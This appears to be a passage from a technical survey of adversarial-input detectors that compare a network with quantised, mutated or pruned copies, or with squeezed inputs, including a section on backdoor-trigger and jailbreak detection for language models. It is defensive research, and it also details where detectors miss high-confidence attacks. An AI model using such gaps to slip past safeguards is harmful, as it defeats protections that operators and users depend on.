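On the CTC model, comparing FP32 with FP16 would have missed most of the attacks, while a comparison with BF16 would have caught more than four-fifths. BF16 stores fewer digits than FP16, so its results differ more from those of FP32. The pattern is reversed on Whisper, so the format with fewer digits isn't always the better choice. The FP16 comparison fails most clearly on the psychoacoustic attacks against the Transformer, 93% of which gave exactly the same sentence in FP16 as in FP32.

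Pizarro and colleagues repeated the detection test on models trained in FP16 and BF16. Across the three training formats, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 for seq2seq, 0.91 to 0.95 for CTC, 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper and 0.75 to 0.78 for the Transformer. They suggest that Whisper and the Transformer do worse because both were pretrained at large scale and already mix precisions internally. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the CTC model also has a pretrained component and did well.

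They compared these figures with those of DistriBlock, an earlier detector from some of the same researchers. It needs only one run of the model and measures how uncertain the model is about each word or part of a word. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every model, ahead of precision-varying prediction on ten of the twelve, level on one and behind on one. Precision-varying prediction can still be useful when the operator sees only the final text, since DistriBlock needs the probabilities behind it. On German recordings, a score combining the two methods reached 0.98 to 0.99 for the CTC models, compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for DistriBlock alone and 0.86 to 0.94 for precision-varying prediction. All these results are for attackers who don't know about the detector.

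A graded score can work better than flagging any mismatch, because a change of format can also alter the transcripts of clean recordings. Pizarro and colleagues report that changing the format hardly affects accuracy, which holds for all their models except the seq2seq model trained in FP16. That model made at least one mistake in 32% of the clearer recordings in FP16 and in 59% in BF16. The two transcripts must therefore have differed for at least 27% of these recordings, and a detector that flagged any difference would have raised a false alarm on each of them. The graded score still reached an AUROC of 0.97 on this model, because the transcripts of attacked recordings changed far more. When the model ran in another format, they differed from the attacker's sentence by about 60% of the words.

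### Image classifiers and confident attacks

Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, tested fixed approximations against stronger attacks. They rebuilt two existing defences for VGG16 and ResNet50, image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and flagged an input as adversarial when the protected and unprotected networks gave it different labels.

The first defence, 2-in-1, runs the network at one of up to 12 levels of quantisation. Samavatian and colleagues tested it with attacks made against fixed 16-bit and 4-bit versions. The second, Defensive Approximation, uses approximate multipliers, which are simplified circuits that save energy or chip area but sometimes return a slightly wrong product. A quantised network rounds its numbers but multiplies the rounded numbers correctly. The approximate multipliers in this test took 8-bit numbers, so these copies had both rounding and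 multiplication errors, and their results don't show what an ordinary 8-bit copy would do.

The attacks used the Carlini-Wagner method and the related EAD method, with different values of κ, the margin by which the wrong class had to lead. Samavatian and colleagues measured confidence as the number of standard deviations by which the top raw score exceeded the average. In one example, they raised the confidence from about 4 to 12 without visibly changing the photograph. Both defences caught many of the weaker attacks but fewer than 50% of those with confidence above 8.

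A copy with one approximate multiplier, called mul8u_KEM, detected an average of 36% of the attacks on VGG16 and 15% on ResNet50, with false-positive rates of 29% and 19%. On ResNet50, it flagged clean images more often than adversarial ones, so flagging images at random at the same rate would have worked better.

These averages depend on the mix of attacks. If all 14 attack settings count equally, detection rises to 43% on VGG16 and 26% on ResNet50. But on ResNet50, the copy caught 11% or fewer of the attacks in nine settings, and it did well mainly against attacks with low κ. For the Carlini-Wagner attacks that limit the total squared change to the image, detection fell as κ rose, as the margin argument predicts. On VGG16, the copy caught 68% or 81% of them at κ = 10, depending on the target class, and 7% or 19% at κ = 70. On ResNet50, it caught 11% or 28% at κ = 30 and none at κ = 140.

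A copy can also fail to reveal an attack because it misclassifies the input too. In an example from *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), a change of up to 0.05 per pixel value, too small to see, misled both a full-precision classifier and its quantised version. Label mismatch would still detect such an attack if the two classifiers gave different wrong labels.

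The five-network vote of Bernhard and colleagues performed differently on the CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Its false-positive rate was 13% on both datasets, if we count each refusal to answer as an alarm. The table shows the percentage of adversarial images made using the full-precision network that triggered a refusal.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
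|---|---|---|
| BIM | 35 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 46 | 85 |
| SPSA | 32 | 78 |

Bernhard and colleagues required all five networks to agree on the house numbers, but only four on CIFAR-10. The house-number classifiers were more accurate, so the stricter rule didn't reject more clean images. Training the networks separately probably helped on both datasets.

### Language models

RN-F, which introduced the layer residual above, compares an FP16 network with a 4-bit copy made after training. Le and colleagues designed it to find contaminated inputs rather than adversarial ones. Some contaminated inputs are items that the model memorised because they appeared many times in its training data. Others contain a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker has taught the model to respond to by tampering with its training. An adversarial input works on a network that nobody has tampered with.

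To create the contamination, Le and colleagues repeated 1% of the training items 100 times and planted triggers such as a 3-by-3-pixel patch or an engine size of 999 in a table. In a third scenario, they fine-tuned the models so that their backdoors would survive quantisation. With 512 clean inputs for calibration, RN-F reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a model for tables, 0.943 on a language model and 0.932 on an image generator. The best competing detector reached 0.889, 0.843 and 0.841. With 64 calibration inputs, RN-F's average fell only from 0.941 to 0.925. The models had 1.2 to 13 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a language model with several billion, so the results are weak evidence of how RN-F would perform on the systems behind a commercial chatbot.

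Le and colleagues' explanation also has a gap. They argue that rounding errors cancel out on clean inputs, because they are equally likely to be positive or negative, and that contaminated inputs push the errors in one direction. But the residual uses absolute values, which can't cancel. Errors spread evenly between −q and q have the same average size, q/2, as errors spread evenly between 0 and q. A one-sided bias alone would therefore leave the residual unchanged, so something else must explain the increase they measured. Larger activations, clipping or errors that accumulate from layer to layer could each produce it. Without knowing the cause, a builder can't assume that adversarial inputs would raise the residual too.

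For chatbots, the most relevant attack is the jailbreak prompt, a text written to make the model produce something that its developer trained it to refuse. No published test appears to compare a full language model with one quantised copy to detect jailbreaks. The closest work, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025), uses a single model. It adds an instruction that encourages the model to agree, then uses the model's confidence in the first word or word fragment of its reply to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Someone could compare this confidence between a full model and its quantised copy, but the detection rate is unknown.

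Comparing a model with one quantised copy may miss successful jailbreaks. According to *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantised language models, compression makes these models especially vulnerable to jailbreaks. If so, a prompt that succeeds on the full model will often succeed on the copy too, and the two answers will be similar. The models would disagree mostly on prompts that the full model refuses and the copy obeys. Flagging those prompts could warn the operator of an attempted attack, but it wouldn't stop attacks that succeed on the full model.

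### Choosing the bit width

The copy needs to be coarse enough not to make the same mistakes as the full model, but close enough to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The most direct way to adjust how coarse it is is to change the number of bits.

An 8-bit copy can be too similar to the original model for the comparison to reveal adversarial inputs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three statistical tests for catching a provider that secretly replaces a language model with a quantised version. None could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. These tests use only what the provider returns, and a detector that sees all the probabilities can measure smaller differences. Still, if two models behave almost identically over a large set of prompts, most attacks on one will probably work on the other.

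Khan and T tested whether disagreement with a very low-precision copy reveals a model's wrong answers, so their AUROC is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. They did not test attacks. The table shows the results for copies of Qwen3-0.6B quantised in groups of 128 weights, compared with the 8-bit version. The score is the probability that the copy gives to everything except the 8-bit version's answer.

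| Copy | Copy's accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit version | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 49.8% | 15.8% | 0.688 |
| 4 bits | 36.8% | 50.6% | 0.550 |
| 3 bits | 24.6% | 74.3% | 0.472 |

The 3-bit copy was close to guessing, since most questions had four options. A copy like this can reverse the signal. If it gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, the L1 distance is 1.44 when the full model is confident (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) but 0.40 when it is unsure (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). The detector would flag the most confident answers, which are usually right. Khan and T saw this reversal with a different graded score, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two. Its AUROC for wrong answers fell to 0.410 at 3 bits.

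The right number of bits depends on the model. Qwen3-1.7B, which has almost three times as many parameters as the smaller model, disagreed with its 6-bit copy on 9.8% of the questions and with its 5-bit copy on 18.5%. The smaller model disagreed with its 6-bit copy on 15.8% and with its 5-bit copy on 32.4%. A setting that works for one network may therefore be too coarse for a smaller one or too fine for a larger one.

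The size of the difference between the copy and the original seems to matter more than whether rounding caused it. Khan and T also added random noise, with the same average squared error as 4-bit rounding, to the weights of the smaller model. Three noisy copies had AUROCs between 0.531 and 0.649, compared with 0.550 for the rounded copy. Across all 14 rounded and noisy copies, the AUROC tended to fall as the share of changed answers rose. They didn't test any copy between 6 and 8 bits, so the best setting for their purpose may lie there.

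Even the best copy added little to what the model's own probabilities showed. On held-out questions, the 6-bit copy's AUROC was 0.684, while the entropy of the 8-bit version's answer (how evenly it spreads its probability over the options) reached 0.682 without a second run. Adversarial inputs could behave differently, because an attack can make a model very confident in a wrong answer. A builder should still check that the copy catches attacks that the full model's confidence would miss.

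Clean accuracy isn't enough to choose a copy either, as Lin and colleagues' easily fooled 5-bit network showed. The practical way to choose is to make several copies, set each copy's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, and compare their detection rates on attacks with small and large margins.

Perhaps no single copy will pass this test. Samavatian and colleagues injected errors into the activations of VGG16 in varying amounts. The detector caught very few attacks at settings below 50%. At 100% it caught most of them but also flagged 80% of clean images. Attacks that the model classified with high confidence needed large errors to change the output, while clean images classified with low confidence could tolerate only small ones. Their own detector, DNNShield, therefore adjusts the amount of error to the full model's confidence in each input.

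## Comparing with many pruned or altered copies

With one copy, label mismatch can only be 0 or 1, and an attack that also fools that copy goes undetected. With many copies, the detector can use the share of them that change the label. This graded score doesn't need the probabilities, but every copy requires another model run.

Suppose each copy changes the label of 5% of clean inputs and 35% of adversarial inputs. A single copy would catch 35% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. With 20 copies, the operator can raise an alarm when at least four change the label. If the copies change labels independently, this happens for 96% of adversarial inputs and 1.6% of clean ones.

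Real inputs, however, differ in how often their labels change across the copies. A clean input near a decision boundary might change its label on 30% of the copies, and adding more copies only makes a false alarm more certain. An adversarial input with a large margin might change its label on only 2% of the copies and go undetected no matter how many are added. Adding copies gives a more precise estimate of an input's rate, but changing that rate requires making the copies differently.

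### Copies with random damage

Wang and colleagues make copies by slightly damaging a trained network at random. They borrowed the idea from mutation testing in software engineering, where programmers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. The damaged copies, or mutants, need no retraining. Wang and colleagues used four kinds of damage, known as mutation operators:

- Gaussian fuzzing replaces some weights with random numbers that have the same average and spread as the weights in that layer.
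- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights inside some neurons.
- Neuron switch swaps neurons within a layer.
- Neuron activation inverse multiplies the weights of some neurons by −1.

The mutation rate is the share of weights or neurons that the operator alters. Wang and colleagues' classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 236 neurons, so a rate of 5% alters 12 of them. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 7,914 neurons, so a rate of 0.5% alters 40.

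Random damage sometimes ruins a network, so Wang and colleagues kept a mutant only if it had at least 90% of the original's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier classified 90.5% of the test images correctly, so its mutants had to reach about 81.5%. This rule limits false alarms, but also how far a mutant can differ from the original. Wang and colleagues checked accuracy on the same test set that supplied their clean images, so false alarms could be somewhat more common on new images.

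The label change rate of an input x is the share of mutants that disagree with the full model f:

ς(x) = (number of mutants fᵢ with fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of mutants).

The table shows the average rate, in percent, over 500 mutants made with neuron activation inverse. The clean images are those the full model classified correctly. The JSMA attack changes a few influential pixels, and the substitute attack uses the fast gradient sign method on a separate network trained to imitate the target.

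| Dataset and mutation rate | Clean | Fast gradient sign | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | 3.9 | 54.5 | 59.1 | 27.7 | 50.3 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 5.1 | 27.9 | 47.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 21.7 |

Lower mutation rates produce a larger relative difference between how often adversarial and clean images change labels. On MNIST, fast gradient sign images changed labels 37 times as often as clean ones at a mutation rate of 1%, and 14 times as often at 5%.

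### A test that stops early

The first few dozen mutants can provide enough evidence to judge an input, so Wang and colleagues avoid running all 500 every time. They use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the evidence as the mutants run and stops once it is strong enough.

The test needs a threshold for the label change rate, ς_h. Wang and colleagues use the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the average clean rate, which is 5.96% in the CIFAR-10 row above. They can also multiply it by a factor greater than 1, which reduces both false alarms and detections. The parameter δ sets a margin around the threshold within which the test doesn't have to be reliable. If δ is a tenth of the threshold, the test compares the rates p₁ = ς_h − δ = 5.36% and p₀ = ς_h + δ = 6.56%.

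After n mutants, z of which changed the label, the test calculates how likely this result would be at the lower rate compared with the higher one:

ratio = [p₁ᶻ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ] / [p₀ᶻ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ].

Two error parameters, α and β, determine when to stop. α limits the chance of clearing an input whose true rate is above the margin, and β limits the chance of flagging one whose true rate is below it. The detector flags the input when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) and clears it when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α. Wang and colleagues set both parameters to 0.05, which gives stopping points of 0.053 and 19.

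The ratio starts at 1. Each label change multiplies it by 0.818, and each unchanged label multiplies it by about 1.013. The table shows the ratio for two made-up inputs, an adversarial one whose label changes on about 40% of the mutants and a clean one whose label never changes.

| Mutants run | Adversarial: label changes | Adversarial: ratio | Clean: label changes | Clean: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
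| 10 | 4 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.23 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.055 | 0 | 1.66 |
| 41 | 17 | 0.045 (alarm) | 0 | 1.68 |
| 100 | – | – | 0 | 3.55 |
| 233 | – | – | 0 | 19.2 (cleared) |

The adversarial input triggers an alarm after 41 mutants, while clearing a clean input takes 233 even if its label never changes. Each label change cancels about 16 unchanged labels, so less stable clean inputs take longer. The published pseudocode recalculates the ratio only after a label change, so it would never clear an input whose label stays the same. Recalculating after every mutant would fix this.

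The choice of δ strongly affects how many mutants the test needs. When δ is a tenth of the threshold, an alarm takes at least 15 label changes. If δ were 30% of the threshold, five could be enough, and an input whose label never changes would pass after 78 mutants instead of 233. But the error limits would no longer cover inputs whose rates are within 30% of the threshold.

### Detection and false alarms

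Wang and colleagues obtained these results with the four operators at the mutation rates in the first table. The detection rates are averages over several attacks, with misclassified clean images also counted as adversarial.

| Dataset and operator | Detection rate | Average mutants used | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 75.5 | 9.2% |
| MNIST, neuron activation inverse | 96.4% | 74.1 | 10.3% |
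| MNIST, neuron switch | 83.9% | 145.3 | 5.3% |
| MNIST, weight shuffling | 91.4% | 105.4 | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian fuzzing | 85.5% | 121.7 | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10, neuron activation inverse | 90.6% | 86.1 | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, neuron switch | 56.6% | 303 | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-10, weight shuffling | 74.8% | 176.2 | 18.4% |

Neuron activation inverse has the highest detection rate on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it flags about one in four correctly classified clean images. The rate over all clean images would be higher, because misclassified ones change labels more often. In one ImageNet test in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019), misclassified clean images changed labels on 41.5% of mutants, compared with 7.1% for correctly classified ones.

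A false-positive rate of 26% is compatible with β = 0.05 because β only limits errors about which side of the threshold an input's label change rate is on. If a clean image's true label change rate is 20%, the test is right to place it above the threshold, but the alarm is still false. Many clean images can exceed the threshold because it is close to the average clean rate.

Changing the network detects some attacks better than changing the input, but not all. Wang and colleagues compared their label change rate with the one in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which is calculated from random changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, changing the network by neuron activation inverse gave the higher AUROC for JSMA (0.973 against 0.875) and Carlini-Wagner (0.926 against 0.839). Random changes to the image did better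 on the fast gradient sign method (0.910 against 0.896) and the substitute attack (0.925 against 0.874).

Inputs with a backdoor trigger need the opposite test. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* that these inputs lie further from the decision boundary than clean ones, because one trigger has to work on many different images. Their detector first runs each input through lightly damaged copies of the network and flags inputs whose labels change too often. It then damages the network heavily enough to change the labels of most clean inputs, and flags any inputs whose labels stay the same.

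### Pruned copies that differ more

Mutants are as large as the original network and have similar decision boundaries. In *GGT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to fix both problems with graph-guided testing, which uses heavily pruned copies. They compared it with mutation testing on CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house-number dataset.

Each copy starts from a random graph of 64 nodes, each linked to three others. Chen and colleagues divide the channels of every layer (the feature maps it passes on) into 64 groups, one for each node. The copy keeps the weights between two groups in successive layers if their nodes are linked, and sets all other weights to zero. In a layer that receives 512 channels, each group has eight, so a group in the next layer takes input from 24 channels instead of 512. This leaves 3/64 of the connections, or 4.7%, and a copy performs 5.22% as many arithmetic operations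 as the original.

Chen and colleagues then retrained each copy. The full models classified 93.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 95.6% of the house numbers correctly. Every copy reached at least 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.4% on the house numbers. The detector calculates the label change rate over these copies and applies the same sequential test, using at most 100 copies per input.

It detected 93.61% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 using an average of 30.04 copies, and 94.46% on the house numbers using 28.50. Chen and colleagues set the error parameters to 5% but don't report a measured false-positive rate. The mutation results show that the actual rate can be several times higher than the parameter.

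They also varied the graph's average shortest path length, which is the average number of links between two nodes. Copies with shorter paths were more accurate and separated clean from adversarial images slightly better. But the AUROC on each attack differed by less than one percentage point between the copies with the shortest and longest average paths. Most of the benefit may therefore come from heavy pruning and retraining, regardless of the graph's exact shape.

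Chen and colleagues also tested the copies on 500 adversarial images that the full model classified with a probability above 0.9. Graph-guided testing detected 94.3% of them on CIFAR-10 and 91.7% on the house numbers, while mutation testing detected 58.7% and 32.6%. With a limit of 20 copies, graph-guided testing detected about 61% on each dataset, and mutation testing detected almost none.

This last result also implies a minimum detection rate for a single copy. An alarm requires at least 15 label changes, so about 61% of these images must have changed label on at least 15 of the 20 pruned copies. One such copy, chosen at random, would therefore catch at least 0.61 × 0.75 ≈ 46% of them by label mismatch alone. It would also raise false alarms, since the least accurate CIFAR-10 copy must disagree with the full model on at least 7.7% of test images. A probability of 0.9 guarantees a raw-score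 lead of only about 2.2, far less than the lead in the strongest attacks on DNNShield, described below.

### Why mutation testing did worse in the second study

When Chen and colleagues reran mutation testing, it detected only 74.74% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, using 51.12 mutants on average. On the house numbers, which Wang and colleagues hadn't tried, it detected 44.79% with 77.16 mutants. Several things had changed since the original CIFAR-10 experiment:

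| | Original experiment | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GoogLeNet | ResNet18 |
| Mutants available per input | 500 | 100 |
| Mutation rate | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Attacks in only one study | Substitute network | One-pixel and local search |

The lower limit on mutants probably explains much of the gap. With the threshold from the worked example, an input whose label changes on 15% of the mutants needs about 150 mutants on average to trigger an alarm, so a limit of 100 would usually miss it. In the original experiment, neuron switch needed an average of 303 mutants on CIFAR-10, about three times that limit.

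The AUROC figures support this explanation. On the four CIFAR-10 attacks that both studies used, neuron activation inverse had an average AUROC of 0.942 in the original experiment and 0.947 in the rerun. The label change rate separated clean and adversarial images about equally well both times, so most of the loss must have come from the threshold and the stopping rule. Graph-guided testing still had a higher AUROC on all four attacks, but its lead was smaller than its lead in detection rate.

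On the house numbers, the signal itself was also weaker. Gaussian fuzzing had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.84 across the attacks, and neuron activation inverse had 0.88 to 0.97, while pruned copies reached 0.98 or more. Without false-positive rates for the rerun, it is hard to say how much better graph-guided testing would be if both detectors had the same false-positive rate.

### Matching the disturbance to the model's confidence

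Mutation testing and graph-guided testing draw from the same collection of copies for every input. DNNShield, a detector by Samavatian and colleagues, makes new copies for each input and removes more weights when the full model is more confident.

DNNShield first runs the full, or dense, network and uses its confidence to set a sparsification rate, the largest share of weights that may be dropped. For each filter (a group of weights that responds to one pattern), it draws a random share between zero and this rate and ignores that share of the filter's weights, starting with the smallest. It then runs the sparsified network and calculates the L1 distance between the two networks' outputs.

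DNNShield uses four thresholds so that it can stop early. Suppose, with made-up values, that they are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4. After the first sparsified run, a distance below 0.3 clears the input and one above 1.4 flags it. If the distance is 0.8, DNNShield tests the input on another random copy. From the second run on, it compares the average distance with the two inner thresholds. If the second distance is 1.2, the average is 1.0, which is above 0.9, so DNNShield flags the input. It treats an input as clean if it is still undecided after a maximum of four or eight runs.

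The flip estimate Φ(−m/s), where m is the margin and s is the typical shift, helps explain why the disturbance should grow with confidence. If s is fixed at 2, a clean input with a margin of 2 changes its label 16% of the time, while an adversarial input with a margin of 12 almost never does. If the disturbance grows with the margin, so that s is a third of m on clean inputs, every clean input changes its label 0.13% of the time. An adversarial input that is three times as sensitive to dropped weights then has s equal to m, so it changes its label 16% of the time, however large its margin.

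This method works only if adversarial inputs are more sensitive to random disturbances than clean inputs with the same margin. Samavatian and colleagues tested this assumption on VGG16 with 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial ImageNet images, running each image eight times with different random disturbances. The L1 distances were larger for adversarial images across the range of confidence and noise levels.

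Samavatian and colleagues also cite a theorem about random noise added to an input. If the top class has probability P₁ under the noise and the runner-up P₂, the input can be moved by up to

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂))

without changing the noisy classifier's answer, where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R is about six times as large as with 0.60 and 0.30. The theorem covers changes to the input, so it supports the use of dropped weights only by analogy.

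### DNNShield's results

DNNShield detected an average of 86% of attacks on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, with a 6% false-positive rate on both. The attacks were the Carlini-Wagner and EAD variants that Samavatian and colleagues also used on the fixed approximate copy in the previous section. That copy missed most or all of the high-κ Carlini-Wagner attacks that limit the total squared change. DNNShield detected 84% or 96% of them on VGG16 (κ = 70), depending on the target class, and 89% or 98% on ResNet50 (κ = 140).

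DNNShield did worst against a Carlini-Wagner attack that changes as few pixel values as possible, catching 67% of the images from one version of the attack on VGG16. Its thresholds also depend partly on the scores of known adversarial images, whereas mutation testing uses only clean images to set its threshold. A new kind of attack that produces smaller L1 distances could fall below DNNShield's thresholds more often than the tested attacks did.

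In the sensitivity study, which weights were dropped mattered as much as how many. When Samavatian and colleagues dropped weights at random, the detector flagged over 90% of clean images, because losing a few large weights can change the output completely. Starting with the smallest weights gave much finer control over the error and kept the false-positive rate low. As with the injected errors in the previous section, neither fixed rate they tried worked well. Dropping up to 20% of the weights caught too few attacks, and dropping up to 80% flagged too many clean images.

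Moving the thresholds made little difference on ResNet50, but on VGG16, where the L1 distances were more spread out, it changed the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

### The cost in extra runs

Mutation testing used an average of 86.1 extra full-size runs to detect attacks on CIFAR-10, and clearing a clean image takes at least 233 at the settings in the worked example. Most inputs to a working system are clean, so the second number better reflects everyday use. Wang and colleagues measured 0.3 milliseconds per run for this small classifier and report that detection takes less than 0.1 seconds if the mutants are made in advance. Making one acceptable mutant with neuron activation inverse took 16 seconds, or over two hours for 500.

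Graph-guided testing needs much less computation. On CIFAR-10 it uses an average of 30.04 copies, which together require about as many operations as 1.6 runs of the full model. The maximum of 100 copies requires as many as 5.2 runs. This saves time only if the software skips the removed connections instead of multiplying by zero. The operator also has to retrain up to 100 networks beforehand and store them.

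DNNShield reaches a decision on more than 80% of clean images after one sparsified run, and fewer than 10% need more than two. Most of its gain in detection comes from the first one or two runs. An L1 distance gives more information than a single label change, so DNNShield needs far fewer runs than a test that requires at least 15 label changes.

How much DNNShield slows classification depends heavily on the hardware. On a custom accelerator that skips dropped weights, classification took 1.53 times as long with ResNet50 and twice as long with VGG16. On an ordinary processor, it took 2.4 to 4.5 times as long. On a graphics card, it took 15 to 25 times as long, mainly because generating random numbers for every filter was slow.

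## Feature squeezing and other detectors that alter the input

Feature squeezing, introduced by Xu and colleagues, compares a model's predictions on an input and on a simplified version of it. Simplification leaves an attacker fewer distinct values to manipulate, so many adversarial changes stop working, while most clean inputs keep their label. The method changes only the input, so it needs no second network or retraining.

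### Simplifying the image

Bit-depth reduction applies the rounding rule from the first section to pixels instead of weights. An 8-bit pixel can take 256 values and a 3-bit pixel only 8. Reducing a pixel value of 180 to 3 bits means dividing it by 255 to get 0.706, multiplying by 7 (2³ − 1) to get 4.94, rounding to 5, and dividing by 7 again. The result is 0.714, or about 182 on the original scale. If an attacker raises the pixel to 188, the same steps give 5.16, which also rounds to 5, so the change disappears. Every value from 164 to 200 becomes 182, but 201 becomes 219. Rounding pixels can therefore magnify a small change, such as one from 200 to 201, just as rounding activations can.

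Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. A 2-by-2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues use the larger. If the window contains 100, 102, 104 and a pixel that an attacker has turned white (255), smoothing replaces the white pixel with 104.

Median smoothing works better than rounding against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, because such large changes survive rounding. On images from one such Carlini-Wagner attack, a CIFAR-10 classifier was right 85% or 88% of the time after median smoothing, depending on the target class, but only 7% or 10% of the time after rounding to 4 bits.

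Non-local smoothing searches a wider area around each pixel, for example 13 by 13 pixels, for small patches that resemble the one around that pixel, and averages them. The noise in the patches tends to cancel out, while edges stay sharp. On clean CIFAR-10 images, one version of this filter lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 91.2%, while the 2-by-2 median filter lowered it to 89.3%.

### The score

For each squeezer, the score is the L1 distance between the model's probabilities for the original image and for the squeezed one. The operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues run several squeezers and keep the highest score. Suppose three squeezers give scores of 0.12, 1.60 and 0.35. The highest, 1.60, is above their CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 and raises an alarm, while the average, 0.69, would not. But the maximum also selects the squeezer that most damages a clean image,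 which raises the threshold.

Xu and colleagues advise against the simpler defence of trusting the squeezed image's label without comparing predictions. If the squeezer turns every pixel black or white, an attacker can submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51, which squeezing turns into any black-and-white image the attacker wants. Comparing the network's predictions for the original and squeezed images exposes this trick.

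Choosing the number of bits involves the same compromise for an input as for a compressed copy of the network. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for bit-depth reduction alone, with each threshold set so that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration exceeded it.

| Bits per colour | CIFAR-10: threshold | CIFAR-10: detection rate | ImageNet: threshold | ImageNet: detection rate |
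|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9997 | 1.3% | 1.9942 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.9967 | 2.2% | 1.9512 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 1.7822 | 40.9% | 1.4417 | 75.1% |
| 4 | 0.7930 | 44.6% | 0.7996 | 66.4% |
| 5 | 0.3301 | 30.9% | 0.3528 | 60.6% |

With 1 bit, the network changes its label for so many clean photographs that the threshold is almost at the maximum of 2, and hardly any attack can exceed it. With 5 bits, clean photographs change much less, but more attacks survive the rounding. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white already, so on MNIST the 1-bit threshold was only 0.0005 and the detection rate was 90.3%.

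### Results on three datasets

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on up to eleven attack settings per dataset, with 100 images for each. The attackers didn't know about the detector. Half of the clean images were used to set the threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate below 5%, and the other half to measure the actual rate. The table shows the best combination of squeezers for each dataset. The detection rates count only attacks that fooled the classifier.

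| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median, non-local | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, median, non-local | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

On ImageNet, the false-positive rate was 8.33%, two-thirds higher than the 5% target. The test half had only about 450 clean images, so this means roughly 37 false alarms instead of 22, and chance may explain part of the excess. Still, a threshold that kept false alarms to 5% would have caught fewer attacks than the reported 85.94%. The detection rates on all three datasets may also be somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images but chose the squeezers by how well they detected these same kinds of attack.

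The averages hide large differences between attacks on colour photographs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| JSMA, two target classes | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested |
| Carlini-Wagner, six versions | 98.1–100% | 91.5–100% |

Xu and colleagues suspect that the fast gradient sign method and BIM evade detection more often because they make larger changes, which the squeezers can't remove. Their measurements don't support this for BIM. On CIFAR-10, the largest change BIM made to any pixel averaged 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Carlini-Wagner attacks that limit this largest change averaged 0.012 to 0.014, yet the detector caught at least 98% of their adversarial inputs.

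The target class may matter more. The three attacks with the lowest detection rates succeed with any wrong label, while the others need a particular one. When any wrong label will do, an attack can produce one that resembles the right class, and the model may still assign that label after the image is squeezed. Consistent with this, the detector caught every Carlini-Wagner image aimed at the class the model rated least likely, but missed some of those aimed at the next class on the list. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

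Feature squeezing detects considerably fewer attacks when it is set to raise fewer false alarms. Xu and colleagues also compared it with MagNet, a detector that cleans up images with a specially trained network, at MagNet's false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 78.8% of successful attacks and MagNet caught 95.6%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 61.9% and MagNet caught 50.5%.

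The accuracy of the protected classifier also matters. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used a CIFAR-10 classifier that was only 78.3% accurate. Their detector, which used a single median filter, caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 20.3% of clean images. They attribute the false alarms to the classifier's unstable predictions. Their threshold also contributed, since they chose it to maximise overall accuracy on a balanced set of images, not to limit false alarms. But it wasn't the only cause, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was also low at 0.871.

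### Hawkeye: training a network on the difference

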